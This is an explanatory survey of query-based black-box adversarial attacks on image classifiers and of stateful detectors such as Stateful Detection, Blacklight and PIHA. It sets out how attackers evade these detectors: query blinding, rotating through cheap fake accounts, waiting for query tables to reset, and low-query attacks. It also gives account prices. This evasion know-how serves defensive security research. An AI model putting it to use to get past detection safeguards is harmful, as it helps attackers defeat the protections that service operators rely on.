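# Can system-level defences hold up against query-based attacks?

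## How query-based attacks work and what defences outside the model can do

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. For example, changes too faint for a person to notice can make a model label a photograph of a panda as another animal. A query-based attack produces such an input without inside knowledge of the model. The attacker sends the model many inputs and uses its answers to work out which changes push it towards a mistake. Any image classifier or malware scanner offered over the internet is exposed to these attacks, because anyone with an account can send queries.

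The company can retrain the model to resist altered inputs, which is a model-level defence. Or it can leave the model as it is and monitor traffic, limit it, ban accounts, or reveal less in each answer. These protections around the model are system-level defences.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation limit

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the faint change that most increased a network's error, and found that the same change could also fool a different network trained on different data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy described such changes as small but deliberately worst-case, meaning that the attacker looks for the most damaging change of a given size. According to *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial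 Perturbations* (2026), this weakness affects most convolutional networks, a type that has long been the standard design for image recognition.

The usual formal definition appears in Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*. A classifier gives image x a score f_k(x) for each class k and answers with the class that scores highest. If y is the correct class, then x̂ is an adversarial example for x when

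arg max_k f_k(x̂) ≠ y  and  ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε,

and x̂ is still a valid image. The number ε is the perturbation limit. Without it an attacker could swap the panda for a photograph of a bus and claim a win. Researchers measure the change in one of two ways: by the largest change to any single pixel value (written ℓ∞), or by ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared changes (ℓ2). With pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 lets each value move by about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack needs one particular wrong label, and usually costs more queries.

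### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can calculate which changes to an input will make it fail. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that the main reason for studying such attacks is to test systems against the worst case. A black-box attacker can at most send queries, so much depends on what the system returns. In a score-based attack, it returns the model's confidence in each class, or at least in the top few. In a hard-label attack, which many papers call decision-based, it returns only the label.

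In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) ran targeted attacks on a classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. The median attack took 11,550 queries when the classifier returned scores and 2.7 million when it returned only labels. Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service, then charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries, so one altered image would have cost about $28 with scores and about $6,500 with labels only.

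Transfer attacks avoid most of these queries. The attacker builds the adversarial example on a surrogate, a model the attacker controls, and then sends the finished image to the target. The image often fails to fool the target. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier transfer attack on Clarifai in which only 18% of the targeted examples transferred.

### Three operations and why the queries crowd together

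In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) break the typical query-based attack into three operations: estimating a gradient, taking a step, and locating the boundary.

Suppose F(x) is the model's confidence that image x shows a dog, and the attacker wants it to rise. The gradient of F is a list with one number per pixel value, giving the rate at which the confidence rises as that value goes up. A black-box attacker can only estimate it, by nudging the image and watching the answer. Nudging one value at a time is hopeless. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, and two queries for each make 536,406 queries for a single gradient. The attack of Ilyas and colleagues, known as NES after the "natural evolutionary strategies" it borrows from, nudges every value at once in random directions and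 takes a weighted average:

g ≈ (1 / σn) · Σ F(x + σuᵢ) · uᵢ,  summed over i = 1, …, n

Here x is the current image, each uᵢ is a random direction, σ sets the size of each change to the image and n is the number of queries. Directions that raise the confidence get more weight than directions that lower it, so the average tends to point towards higher confidence. The directions come in opposite pairs, which removes much of the noise.

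A two-pixel image can show how this works. Both pixels have a value of 0.5, and the model's confidence in "dog" is 0.100. The confidence rises at a rate of 2 with the first pixel and falls at a rate of 1 with the second, but the attacker doesn't know these rates. We set σ to 0.001 and use simple directions instead of random ones to keep the arithmetic short.

| Query | Direction | Confidence in "dog" |
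|---|---|---|
| (0.501, 0.501) | (1, 1) | 0.101 |
| (0.499, 0.499) | (−1, −1) | 0.099 |
| (0.501, 0.499) | (1, −1) | 0.103 |
| (0.499, 0.501) | (−1, 1) | 0.097 |

Multiplying each confidence by its direction and adding the results gives (0.008, −0.004). Dividing by σn, which is 0.004, gives (2, −1), the true gradient. NES uses only the signs of the gradient, so a step of 0.01 raises the first pixel to 0.51 and lowers the second to 0.49, and the confidence rises to 0.13. If a step would exceed the perturbation limit, the attack clips the image back to it. The attacker then sends four new queries around the new point.

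All four queries in the table are the same image to two decimal places. Real attacks also send nearly identical queries. Ilyas and colleagues used a σ of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step, with 50 queries for each gradient estimate, and moved the image in steps of 0.01. Their median attack took 11,550 queries, or about 230 batches of 50 near-copies. Every batch centres on a point within 0.05 of the original in each pixel value.

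The attacker cannot fix this by using larger nudges. The confidence surface curves over a wider region, so the formula no longer measures the slope at the point that matters. In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) prove a bound for their version of the formula in which the possible error in direction grows with the square of the nudge.

Their attack sees only labels, which is why it needs the third operation. Deep inside the region that the model labels "panda", every small change to the image returns "panda" and the attacker learns nothing. Small changes are informative only at the decision boundary, the surface where the label flips. To find it, the attacker starts with an image that the model already labels as something else, perhaps the original buried in noise, and runs a binary search on the line between that image and the original. The attacker queries the midpoint,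 keeps the half in which the label flips, and repeats. These queries also bunch up. If the two images are 64 units apart, the second query falls 16 units from the first, the third 8 from the second, and the tenth about 0.06 from the ninth.

At the boundary, the attacker can use the same averaging but replace the confidence with +1 for a wrong label and −1 for the right one. The attacker steps in the estimated direction, halving the step until the resulting image is wrongly labelled, and then searches back towards the original panda image. Each round should produce a wrongly labelled image that looks more like the panda.

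An attack can succeed with very poor estimates of the gradient if it takes enough steps that are each slightly in the right direction. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) calculate in *QEBA* that 100 queries on a 224-by-224 colour image give an estimate whose expected cosine similarity to the true gradient is about 0.02, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

### The attacks that recur

Six attacks serve as the standard opponents in tests of system-level defences.

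- **NES** is the score-based attack of the worked example. It also has a much slower label-only version.
- **Square**, from Andriushchenko and colleagues, reads scores but estimates no gradient. It changes the colour of a randomly placed square, keeps the change if it helps, and moves on to smaller squares.
- **Boundary**, from Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, was the first effective hard-label attack on large image classifiers. It starts from a wrongly labelled image and wanders along the boundary, keeping only the moves that leave the label wrong.
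- **HopSkipJump**, from Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, runs all three operations in a loop.
- **QEBA** is HopSkipJump with the nudges drawn from a smaller family of patterns, such as smooth, low-frequency ones. Li and colleagues used it against two commercial face-recognition services, Face++ and Microsoft Azure.
- **SurFree**, from Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020), in *SurFree*, is a hard-label attack that spends no queries on gradients. It tries random directions, and treats the boundary as locally flat to work out how far to move in each.

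Feng and colleagues set out which attack uses which operation:

| Attack | Reads | Estimates a gradient | Takes steps | Locates the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | scores | yes | yes | no |
| Square | scores | no | yes | no |
| HopSkipJump | label | yes | yes | yes |
| QEBA | label | yes | yes | yes |
| SurFree | label | no | yes | yes |
| Boundary | label | no | yes | yes |

Maho and colleagues trace the techniques behind these attacks, including binary search and gradient estimation at the boundary, to work from 1997 onwards on removing hidden watermarks from images. They report that the number of queries needed per image has fallen from around a million for the first hard-label attacks to tens of thousands and then a few thousand. SurFree is designed to need a thousand or fewer. NIST says recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000.

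### Defences around the model

NIST names three kinds of defence that have proved resilient against adversarial examples: training on adversarial examples, averaging the model's answers over random noise, and formal verification. All three work on the model or the function it computes, and they reduce accuracy, require more computation, or both. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023), which trains a model to cover what system-level defences miss, reports that the best comparable adversarially trained ImageNet model classified 63% of ordinary images correctly, against 80% for an undefended one, a loss few companies would accept. Most system-level defences don't affect the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, which is much of their appeal.

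Keeping the weights secret is the simplest of them. It rules out white-box attacks on the model itself and does nothing against transfer.

A service can withhold the model's scores and return only its decision. In 2018 experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, this meant attackers needed more than 200 times as many queries, but better hard-label attacks, which use only the decision, have since removed much of that advantage. A service can also return the scores but distort them. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) shapes the scores to give attackers misleading gradients, which adds about 15% to the computing time per answer. In its tests, which included adaptive attacks, attack success fell in every configuration and ordinary accuracy did not drop. However, the method is designed to stop score-based attacks, and hard-label attacks do not use the scores.

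Rate limits cap how fast an account can send queries. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright report that Google limited its image service to 1,800 requests a minute in 2019. At that rate, an attack that needs 2.7 million queries takes 25 hours, one that needs 11,550 takes under seven minutes, and one that needs 1,000 takes about half a minute. A limit loose enough for business customers is therefore no longer much of an obstacle.

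That leaves monitoring, with rejections or bans to back it up. The case for it comes from the crowding of the queries. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, argued that an attacker who must sample points near the current image, and then move by small steps, leaves a trail of suspiciously similar inputs. No single input need look odd. The defender has to remember the earlier ones, and a detector that does so is called stateful. It has six parts:

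1. The **classifier** is the model under protection.
2. The **feature extractor** turns each query into a compact description, for instance a list of numbers from a neural network or a set of hashes (short fingerprints computed from the pixels).
3. The **query store** holds the descriptions of past queries, either for each account separately or, as in the detector Blacklight, for all users together.
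4. The **similarity procedure** measures how far the new description lies from its nearest neighbours in the store.
5. The **threshold** fixes how close is too close. A query that crosses it causes a collision.
6. The **action** is what follows a collision: the system rejects the query or bans the account.

Feng and colleagues treat the threshold as part of the action, but either can fail without the other. A stricter threshold flags more attacks but also more honest customers. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which are nearly identical but harmless. Any claim about how many attacks a detector stops should therefore include its false positive rate, the share of ordinary queries it wrongly flags.

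Chen, Carlini and Wagner point out that a transfer attack is developed offline on another model, so it leaves no sequence of queries for a detector to find.

### The open question

Developers can publish good results for these defences against the six attacks in their unmodified form, but a serious attacker will use an adaptive attack, one designed or tuned for the particular defence. NIST describes a history of defences that passed weak tests and then failed against stronger attacks. A researcher who runs an attack badly without noticing will also report a strong defence, and Brendel and colleagues complained as early as 2017 that it is often very hard to tell whether an attack failed because the model is robust or because the attack is weak.

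Defenders can also miss failed attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues consider tasks such as authentication and malware detection, where a failed attack gets the attacker caught at once. But when an attack on a photo-labelling service fails, the service labels the altered picture of a panda "panda", as it would any other picture of a panda. If 18% of an attacker's transferred images work and failures have no consequences, ten images yield about two successes. If the first failure closes the account, most attackers never get to try a second image. How well system-level defences hold up against attackers who know about them may therefore depend as much on whether the defender notices failed attempts as on how well the detector measures similarity.

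## The first detector of repeated queries, and attackers with several accounts

Chen, Carlini and Wagner describe Stateful Detection, which they published in 2019, as the first system to use a record of past queries to catch someone building an adversarial example. It bans an account as soon as it detects an attack. The attacker can continue from another account, but the researchers assumed that opening each one requires something, such as a phone number, a credit card or a fee. They therefore measured the defence by the number of accounts an attacker uses up for each adversarial example.

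### How the detector decides

The detector keeps a separate history for each account. It uses a small neural network, the similarity encoder, trained to turn each image into a list of 256 numbers so that images that look alike get lists that are close together. The detector compares these lists rather than raw pixels, because a slight shift or rotation changes many pixel values but leaves the picture looking the same. Storing the lists also takes less space than storing customers' pictures and is better for privacy.

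The encoder learns from pairs of images. Training tries to reduce

L = ‖eᵢ − eₚ‖² + max(0, m² − ‖eⱼ − eₙ‖²),

where eᵢ and eₚ are the encodings of an image and an altered copy of it (rotated, cropped or brightened, for instance), and eⱼ and eₙ are the encodings of two different images. The first term pulls the copy towards its original. The second pushes different images apart until the distance between them reaches m, and then drops to zero.

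When a query arrives, the detector finds the k nearest encodings in that account's history and takes the mean of the k distances. If the mean falls below a threshold, the detector flags the query. The system then clears the history and bans the account, either at once or after a random number of further queries. The random delay makes it harder for the attacker to work out which query the detector flagged.

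The detector uses k = 50. An honest customer may well send two or three versions of one photograph but will seldom send fifty. A larger k therefore allows a more generous threshold for the same number of false alarms, though the gain levels off at about 50. However, the detector can't flag anything until an account has sent 50 queries.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. If an honest user sent in all 50,000 training images in random order, the detector would flag 0.1% of them, or about 50, and a single flag is enough for a ban. Someone who sends fewer images has fewer near neighbours in the history and should trigger flags less often. They concede that a real service may need a lower rate.

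### What it caught

The first tests ran two unmodified attacks against a CIFAR-10 classifier that returned only labels. Each attack had to produce a particular wrong label within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, and both eventually succeeded on every image. The label-only version of NES averaged 325,200 queries and 6,377 detections per image, while Boundary averaged 14,720 queries and 288 detections. An attacker would therefore have needed hundreds or thousands of accounts to attack one image.

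Both results work out at one detection for every 51 queries, so the detector caught unmodified attacks as fast as its design allows. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022) explains that the detector needs k stored queries before it can check the next one, and starts again from an empty history after each ban, so it can register at most one detection per k + 1 queries. The number of accounts an attacker needs therefore depends mainly on how many queries the attack takes, and attackers keep reducing that number.

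This defence can't detect transfer attacks, so the authors combined it with a classifier trained on adversarial examples from several other models. This cut the success rate of one common transfer attack from 74% to 14%, but raised the classifier's error rate on ordinary images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

### Query blinding

Chen and colleagues also designed query blinding, an attack on their own detector. The attacker wants to know how the model classifies an image x without showing x to the detector. A blinding function turns x into one or more altered queries, and a revealing function infers the model's answer for x from its answers to those queries. In the simplest version, the attacker sends one rotated or brightened copy and assumes that x would get the same label.

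They tried eight such transformations with NES, and also trained a neural network to produce disguises. These are some of the results:

| Disguise | Success rate | Queries | Detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0% | – | – |
| Rotation | 7% | 10,200 | 198 |
| Brightness, mild | 55% | 13,500 | 264 |
| Brightness, strong | 43% | 24,500 | 481 |
| Learned disguise | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |

These detection counts are far below the 6,377 for unmodified NES, but the disguises account for little of the drop. The authors had also cut the number of labels that NES samples at each point from 50 to 2. When they kept it at 50 and disguised the queries by rescaling the pixel values, the attack took about 337,000 queries and set off 6,614 detections.

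The simple disguises failed because a change large enough to hide a query also makes its result less useful to the attacker. NES measures the effect of changing pixel values by about 0.001. The mild brightness disguise shifts every pixel value by up to 0.09, so the returned label may depend more on the shift than on the change NES is measuring. The detector still flagged these queries at its maximum rate. The strong version made the gradient estimates worse, so the attack needed more queries, which gave the detector more chances to catch it. The detector's encoder had been trained on the same kinds of transformation. A simpler detector that compared raw pixels would have caught this attack only 60 times instead of 481.

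The disguised answers hurt Boundary even more, cutting its success rate from 100% to 2%. Boundary sets its step size according to earlier answers, and the disguised ones made its steps so small that it stalled.

The learned disguise did better. It used a network trained to produce versions of an image that were far apart in pixel values but kept the same label on a stand-in classifier. It set off one detection per 138 queries, fewer than half as many as an undisguised attack of the same length would have. Still, 97 accounts for one picture is a lot, and that count excludes the accounts the attacker would lose on the 24% of runs that failed.

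All this assumes that the service returns only labels. If it returns confidence scores, blinding works. The attacker picks a random direction r and queries two points a long way from x, at x + d·r and x + (d + ε)·r. Over short distances a neural network often behaves roughly like a straight line, so the two scores y₀ and y₁ show how fast the confidence is changing, and the attacker can extrapolate back:

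f(x) ≈ y₀ + (d/ε)(y₀ − y₁).

Suppose d is 10, ε is 1 and the scores are 0.40 and 0.42. The confidence rises by 0.02 per unit, so at x it should be 0.40 − 10 × 0.02 = 0.20. The attacker never sends x, and can average over several directions to reduce the error. Chen and colleagues confirmed that this approach let the score-based version of NES succeed against their detector. Their claim that the defence withstands query blinding therefore holds only for services that hide their scores.

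### Fifty queries per account

An attacker with several accounts doesn't need to disguise the queries. The detector keeps a separate history for each account, so it can't connect the fifty-first query of an attack with the first fifty if it comes from a new account. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) ran five attacks against Stateful Detection and let the attacker continue after each detection. Stateful Detection detected every attack, after 52 to 54 queries on average, but flagged less than 2% of the queries, and the attacks succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival detector, but their figures agree with the limit of one detection per 51 queries.

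Feng and colleagues measured the number of accounts directly in 2023. Their attacker first tests what kind of memory the system has by sending the same image repeatedly from one account until the system bans the account, then sending that image from a second account. If the second account gets an answer, the system keeps a separate memory for each account, and the attacker can run an ordinary attack and change accounts after each ban. The figures below include the test, which takes about 50 queries and one extra account.

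| Attack | Queries | Queries ÷ 50, rounded up | Accounts measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 67 | 2 | 2 |
| SurFree | 146 | 3 | 3 |
| Boundary | 680 | 14 | 14 |
| NES | 861 | 18 | 18 |
| QEBA | 948 | 19 | 19 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,063 | 22 | 21 |

Square succeeded on 98% of images and the other attacks on all of them. Dividing the number of queries by 50 gives the number of accounts to within one. Without the test, Square would need only about 17 queries, so an attacker who already knew about the per-account memory could finish on one account without setting off the detector.

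The number of accounts needed has fallen since 2019 partly because the conditions were easier. NES had access to scores this time, and Boundary could produce any wrong label. HopSkipJump is the fairest comparison because it had access only to labels and had to produce a particular wrong one, although it worked under an ℓ2 limit instead of an ℓ∞ one. It needed 21 accounts, compared with 288 for Boundary in 2019.

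An attacker who knows that k is 50 can also switch accounts before the ban. Chen and colleagues suggested that a service might delete stored queries after a fixed time, such as 100 hours. If it did, the attacker could leave the accounts idle for that long and reuse them on the next picture.

Lowering k would let each account make fewer queries before being detected. But Feng and colleagues point out that, according to the 2019 paper's analysis, this would cause far more false alarms. With k = 5, a customer who uploads six nearly identical holiday photographs could be mistaken for an attacker. The defender could avoid this by tightening the threshold, but then an attacker could evade detection with smaller changes to each query.

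### What an account costs

Chen and colleagues calculated how much time and money an attack would take, but only for an attacker who uses one account and is assumed to know when the next query would trigger a flag. If the service keeps queries for 100 hours, this attacker has to wait 100 hours to avoid each of the 97 detections, which adds up to more than a year. If it keeps the last 10,000 queries, the attacker has to send 10,000 irrelevant queries each time to clear the history. At Google's price of $1.50 per thousand queries, this raises the bill from $20 to about $1,500. If 97 accounts cost less than that, the attacker would do better to switch accounts after each detection.

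Feng and colleagues and Li and colleagues both assumed that fake accounts are easy to get, and there is now good evidence of what they cost. Most online platforms ask new users to confirm a code sent by text message, and *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) tracks what vendors charge to get past this check on more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025: $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan.

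At the US price, the 97 accounts for the learned disguise would cost about $25 and the 21 for HopSkipJump about $5.50. At the Japanese price, HopSkipJump's accounts would cost about $104. The 6,377 accounts for label-only NES would cost about $1,660 even at the US price, so the defence does make a slow attack expensive.

Cheap accounts weaken another of the 2019 paper's arguments. An attacker could try to learn how the secret encoder works by watching which sequences of queries lead to a ban. The paper considered this unlikely to be effective because it would take thousands of accounts. But a thousand accounts cost $260 at the US price, and what the attacker learns about the encoder is useful for every later picture.

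These prices are for a text-message check, and a working account can cost more. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. A paid image-recognition service usually requires a payment card too. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID. Identity checks raise the price, but verified accounts are still sold. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* lists a wholesaler of TikTok accounts that have already passed China's real-name check, and a seller of trusted Google advertising accounts for up to €300 each. At €300 each, 21 accounts would cost €6,300, which would put off most people who want to fool a photo-labelling service but perhaps not someone attacking a bank's identity check.

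Well-funded groups can run far more accounts. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic alleged that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy abilities from its language model Claude, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic said that a new account replaced each one it banned and that one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. *Enhancing Stateful Detection* (2026) still lists access to multiple accounts as the way around account-level defences.

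Making accounts expensive does not stop an attack that needs only one. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that uses only the model's predicted labels and counts any wrong label as a success. On a standard ImageNet classifier with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, it succeeded on 55% of images within 50 queries. On four commercial image-labelling services, including Google's, it succeeded on 75% to 100% of images, with a median of 21 to 23 queries. A detector that needs 50 stored queries before it can check the next one could not have flagged most of those attacks.

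## Blacklight: one shared record of queries, and its cost in false alarms

Stateful Detection loses track of an attack each time the attacker changes accounts. Blacklight instead compares every query with a single table of recent queries from all users. When it finds a close match, it rejects the query but leaves the account open. Li and colleagues tested it against five attacks in 2020, and against eight in the version they presented at USENIX Security in 2022.

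Stateful Detection would be far too slow if it also kept everyone's queries in one history. With a million CIFAR-10 images stored, Li and colleagues found that checking one query took 12 seconds, while the classifier took 50 milliseconds. Comparing raw pixels was even slower, taking 23 minutes to check one 224-by-224 photograph against a million others. A shared history needs a short description of each image that a computer can look up directly.

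Companies already use perceptual hashes to find altered copies of a picture, for instance in copyright disputes, but these hashes produce too many false matches to be used for detecting attacks. One common perceptual hash wrongly flagged more than 10% of a set of Flickr photographs and 67% of a set of video frames. On ImageNet, consecutive queries in an attack were 20 to 380 times closer together than two ordinary images picked at random, so Blacklight can require a near-exact match.

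### How Blacklight makes a fingerprint

Blacklight processes each query in five steps:

1. It rounds every pixel value, from 0 to 255, into bins 50 wide, after adding a secret random offset that hides where the bins begin.
2. It lays the rounded values out in one long row and slides a window of 20 values along it, one place at a time.
3. It turns the contents of each window into a number with a one-way hash function. The same contents always give the same number, but the numbers look random and nobody can work backwards from them.
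4. It keeps the 50 largest numbers as the image's fingerprint.
5. It rejects the query if the fingerprint shares more than 25 numbers with any fingerprint in the table.

In a toy version of Blacklight, a picture has eight pixel values, the window covers three of them, and the fingerprint has four hashes. The system rejects any query that shares more than two hashes with an earlier query. We leave out the secret offset. To compute each hash, we read the three rounded digits in a window as one number, multiply it by 37, and take the remainder after dividing by 101.

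The first picture has the values 12, 63, 118, 171, 134, 88, 27 and 205, which round down to bins 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 and 4. Its six windows give these hashes:

| Window | 012 | 123 | 232 | 321 | 210 | 104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | 40 | 6 | 100 | 60 | 94 | 10 |

The four largest are 100, 94, 60 and 40. Three more queries then arrive:

| Query | Pixel values | Bins | Fingerprint | Shared with first | Result |
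|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value nudged by 2 | 14, 61, 120, 169, 136, 86, 29, 203 | 01232104 | 100, 94, 60, 40 | 4 | rejected |
| Last value lowered by 7 | 12, 63, 118, 171, 134, 88, 27, 198 | 01232103 | 100, 94, 74, 60 | 3 | rejected |
| A different picture | 210, 180, 40, 95, 222, 140, 61, 15 | 43014210 | 94, 53, 27, 23 | 1 | answered |

Rounding removes the small nudges entirely. Lowering the last value moves it into another bin, but this replaces only one hash in the fingerprint. The different picture shares the window 210 with the first by chance, which is why one shared hash is not enough to reject a query.

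Blacklight keeps only the 50 largest hashes as an image's fingerprint, a way of sampling the image that takes little computation. Nearly identical images have nearly the same hashes, so their fingerprints are nearly the same too. Blacklight also mixes a secret value into the hash function, so the attacker can't tell which windows of the image will end up in the fingerprint.

A real CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and so 3,053 windows. NES changes each value by about a quarter of a brightness step. This moves roughly one value in 250, or about 12 per image, into another bin. Each value belongs to at most 20 windows, so at most about 240 hashes change, and about 46 of the 50 in the fingerprint should stay the same.

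Li and colleagues also put a formal limit on the chance of a match. If an image has N hashes, of which D differ from those of an earlier image, and the fingerprint keeps S of them, the probability of sharing more than T is at most

Σ C(N − D, k) · C(D, S − k) / C(N, S),  summed over k = T + 1, …, S

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the chance of drawing more than T unchanged hashes in S random draws. With T at half of S, it drops steeply once more than half of the hashes have changed. An attacker therefore has to alter about half the windows, and has to do it again for each new query, because the query must differ from every earlier one.

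Blacklight indexes fingerprints by their hashes, so it can find matches without searching the whole table. Checking a CIFAR-10 image took 4 to 8 milliseconds with a million queries stored. Each fingerprint takes about 1.6 kilobytes, so the 300 million images a day that Li and colleagues cite for Facebook's content moderation would produce about 480 gigabytes of fingerprints a day. They assume that the defender empties the table every day or two.

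### Results against known attacks

Li and colleagues chose to reject flagged queries rather than ban accounts, because a ban severely harms a wrongly flagged customer but hardly affects an attacker with spare accounts. They also considered sending misleading answers, but that takes more computation, and the defender must make sure that none of the false answers is accidentally useful. But rejection works only if the detector catches nearly every query in an attack, since the attacker learns something from each one that gets through.

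Blacklight caught nearly all of them in the 2020 tests. Li and colleagues ran each attack on 100 CIFAR-10 images, let it continue after rejections, and stopped it at 100,000 queries. ECO, the only attack here not described in earlier sections, uses scores but does not estimate a gradient.

| Attack | Median queries with no defence | Queries before detection | Share of queries flagged | Success against Blacklight |
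|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, scores | 1,961 | 2 | 98.4% | 0% |
| NES, labels only | 6,447 | 2 | 98.4% | 0% |
| Boundary | 2,076 | 28 | 68.8% | 0% |
| ECO | 760 | 2 | 99.6% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 957 | 6 | 96.4% | 0% |

Boundary closes in on the original slowly, so its early queries are further apart. Nearly a third of them got an answer, but the attack never succeeded. In 2022 Li and colleagues raised Boundary's limit to a million queries, with the same result. They also added QEBA, SurFree and a variant of HopSkipJump, and used up to 1,000 images per attack. Every attack failed on all four image collections. Some of these failures are weak evidence for the defence, because label-only NES succeeded on only 20% of ImageNet images without it. HopSkipJump's failure is much stronger evidence, since it succeeded on 99% without the defence.

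Feng and colleagues independently repeated the test in 2023 with the six standard attacks, including Square, which Li and colleagues had not tried. None succeeded against Blacklight on any of three image collections. However, the attacks stopped at the first rejection, so the result confirms only that Blacklight detects unmodified attacks before they can finish.

Li and colleagues also attacked their own detector. In the 2020 version, an attacker who knew every setting except the secret hash values calculated the smallest change that would keep each new query's fingerprint different enough from all earlier ones. The required change grew with every query and exceeded the perturbation limit after 23 queries if no hash could repeat, or after 533 if the attacker allowed as many repeats as the threshold permits. A limit of 533 queries is too low for HopSkipJump, which took a median of 957, but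 far above the roughly 17 that Square needed against Stateful Detection when any wrong label counted as a success. The test therefore did not rule out efficient attacks, and Feng and colleagues later broke Blacklight with attacks that learn from its rejections.

### Waiting for the table to empty

Each reset empties the table, so the attacker can start again with no recorded queries. Li and colleagues simulated an attacker who stops at each rejection and resumes after the next reset. On CIFAR-10, the fastest attack, HopSkipJump, needed an average of 1,092 resets, or about three years at one reset a day. Boundary would take more than six years, and label-only NES about 180 years.

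HopSkipJump sent 1,125 queries over those 1,092 days, barely more than one a day, so it took three years mostly because it needs so many queries. If the 2026 attack that fooled commercial services with a median of 21 to 23 queries also got one answer a day, it would finish in about three weeks. An attacker could also work on a thousand pictures at once, since queries about different pictures would rarely match. The first success would take just as long, but the rest would come at about the same time.

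### PIHA, a more tolerant fingerprint

*PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) kept the shared table and the rejections but replaced the fingerprint with a perceptual hash. PIHA blurs the image slightly, keeps only the hue, and adds up the hue values in blocks of 7 by 7 pixels. It then records how each block compares with its neighbours, a standard way of describing texture. Small changes to single pixels mostly cancel out within a block. PIHA therefore relies on the broad pattern of colour staying the same, rather than on some windows staying identical after rounding, as Blacklight does.

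PIHA did slightly worse than Blacklight against unmodified attacks. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, Square succeeded on 23% to 29% of images. It needed about three queries on average and succeeded before PIHA had rejected anything. NES succeeded on 14% of ImageNet images and 39% of celebrity faces. The other four attacks failed every time.

### The trade-off between detection and false alarms

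Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, prove limits on how well any detector of this kind can tell attack queries from ordinary ones. They define two rates:

- The **detection rate**, α_det, is the probability that an image with a random nudge added collides with the original.
- The **false positive rate**, α_fp, is the probability that two ordinary images collide.

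They begin with a simplified detector that rounds each value to the nearest whole number and reports a collision when two images round to the same thing. Ordinary images cluster around whole numbers, and the attacker adds a random nudge drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation β. For an image with a single value, the limit is

α_det ≤ 1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β)) · (1 − α_fp),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. The first bracket is the probability that a nudge exceeds half a unit, which is enough to push a value from the centre of one bin into the next.

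With β at 0.5, that probability is about 32%. If the defender accepts 1% false positives, the detection rate can be at most 69%. Accepting 10% raises that maximum only to 71%, whereas halving the nudge raises it to 95% with false positives still at 1%. In this model, the maximum detection rate depends much more on the size of the attacker's nudges than on the defender's tolerance for false alarms.

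The more general result covers any detector that describes images with features and reports a collision when two sets of features lie within a threshold τ. It assumes that the features roughly preserve distance: if two images are a distance r apart, their features are between K_L·r and K_U·r apart. Let M be the average distance between two ordinary images and ‖δ‖ the length of the attacker's nudge. Then

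α_det ≤ P(‖δ‖ ≤ R), where R = (K_U / K_L) · M / (1 − α_fp).

To keep the false positive rate within α_fp, the threshold τ can be at most K_U·M/(1 − α_fp). If τ were larger, too many pairs of ordinary images would fall within it, by Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its average. Any nudge longer than τ/K_L moves the features by more than τ and so escapes detection. Substituting the largest permitted τ into τ/K_L gives R.

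This limit hardly constrains detection in a varied stream of photographs. R is always at least M, and Li and colleagues found attack queries at least 20 times closer together than ordinary images. Nearly every nudge is therefore shorter than R, and the theorem allows a detection rate close to 100%. It proves a trade-off between the two rates, but it doesn't rule out a good detector for ordinary photographs.

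Its definition of a false positive is also more lenient than the one that matters to customers. The theorem considers one pair of images, while a real query is compared with every entry in the table. If matches were independent, a detector with a million stored queries would need a false-match probability of about two in a billion per pair to keep wrongful rejections to 0.2% of new queries. The theorem also assumes that features change smoothly with the image, whereas the hashes in Blacklight and PIHA can change abruptly.

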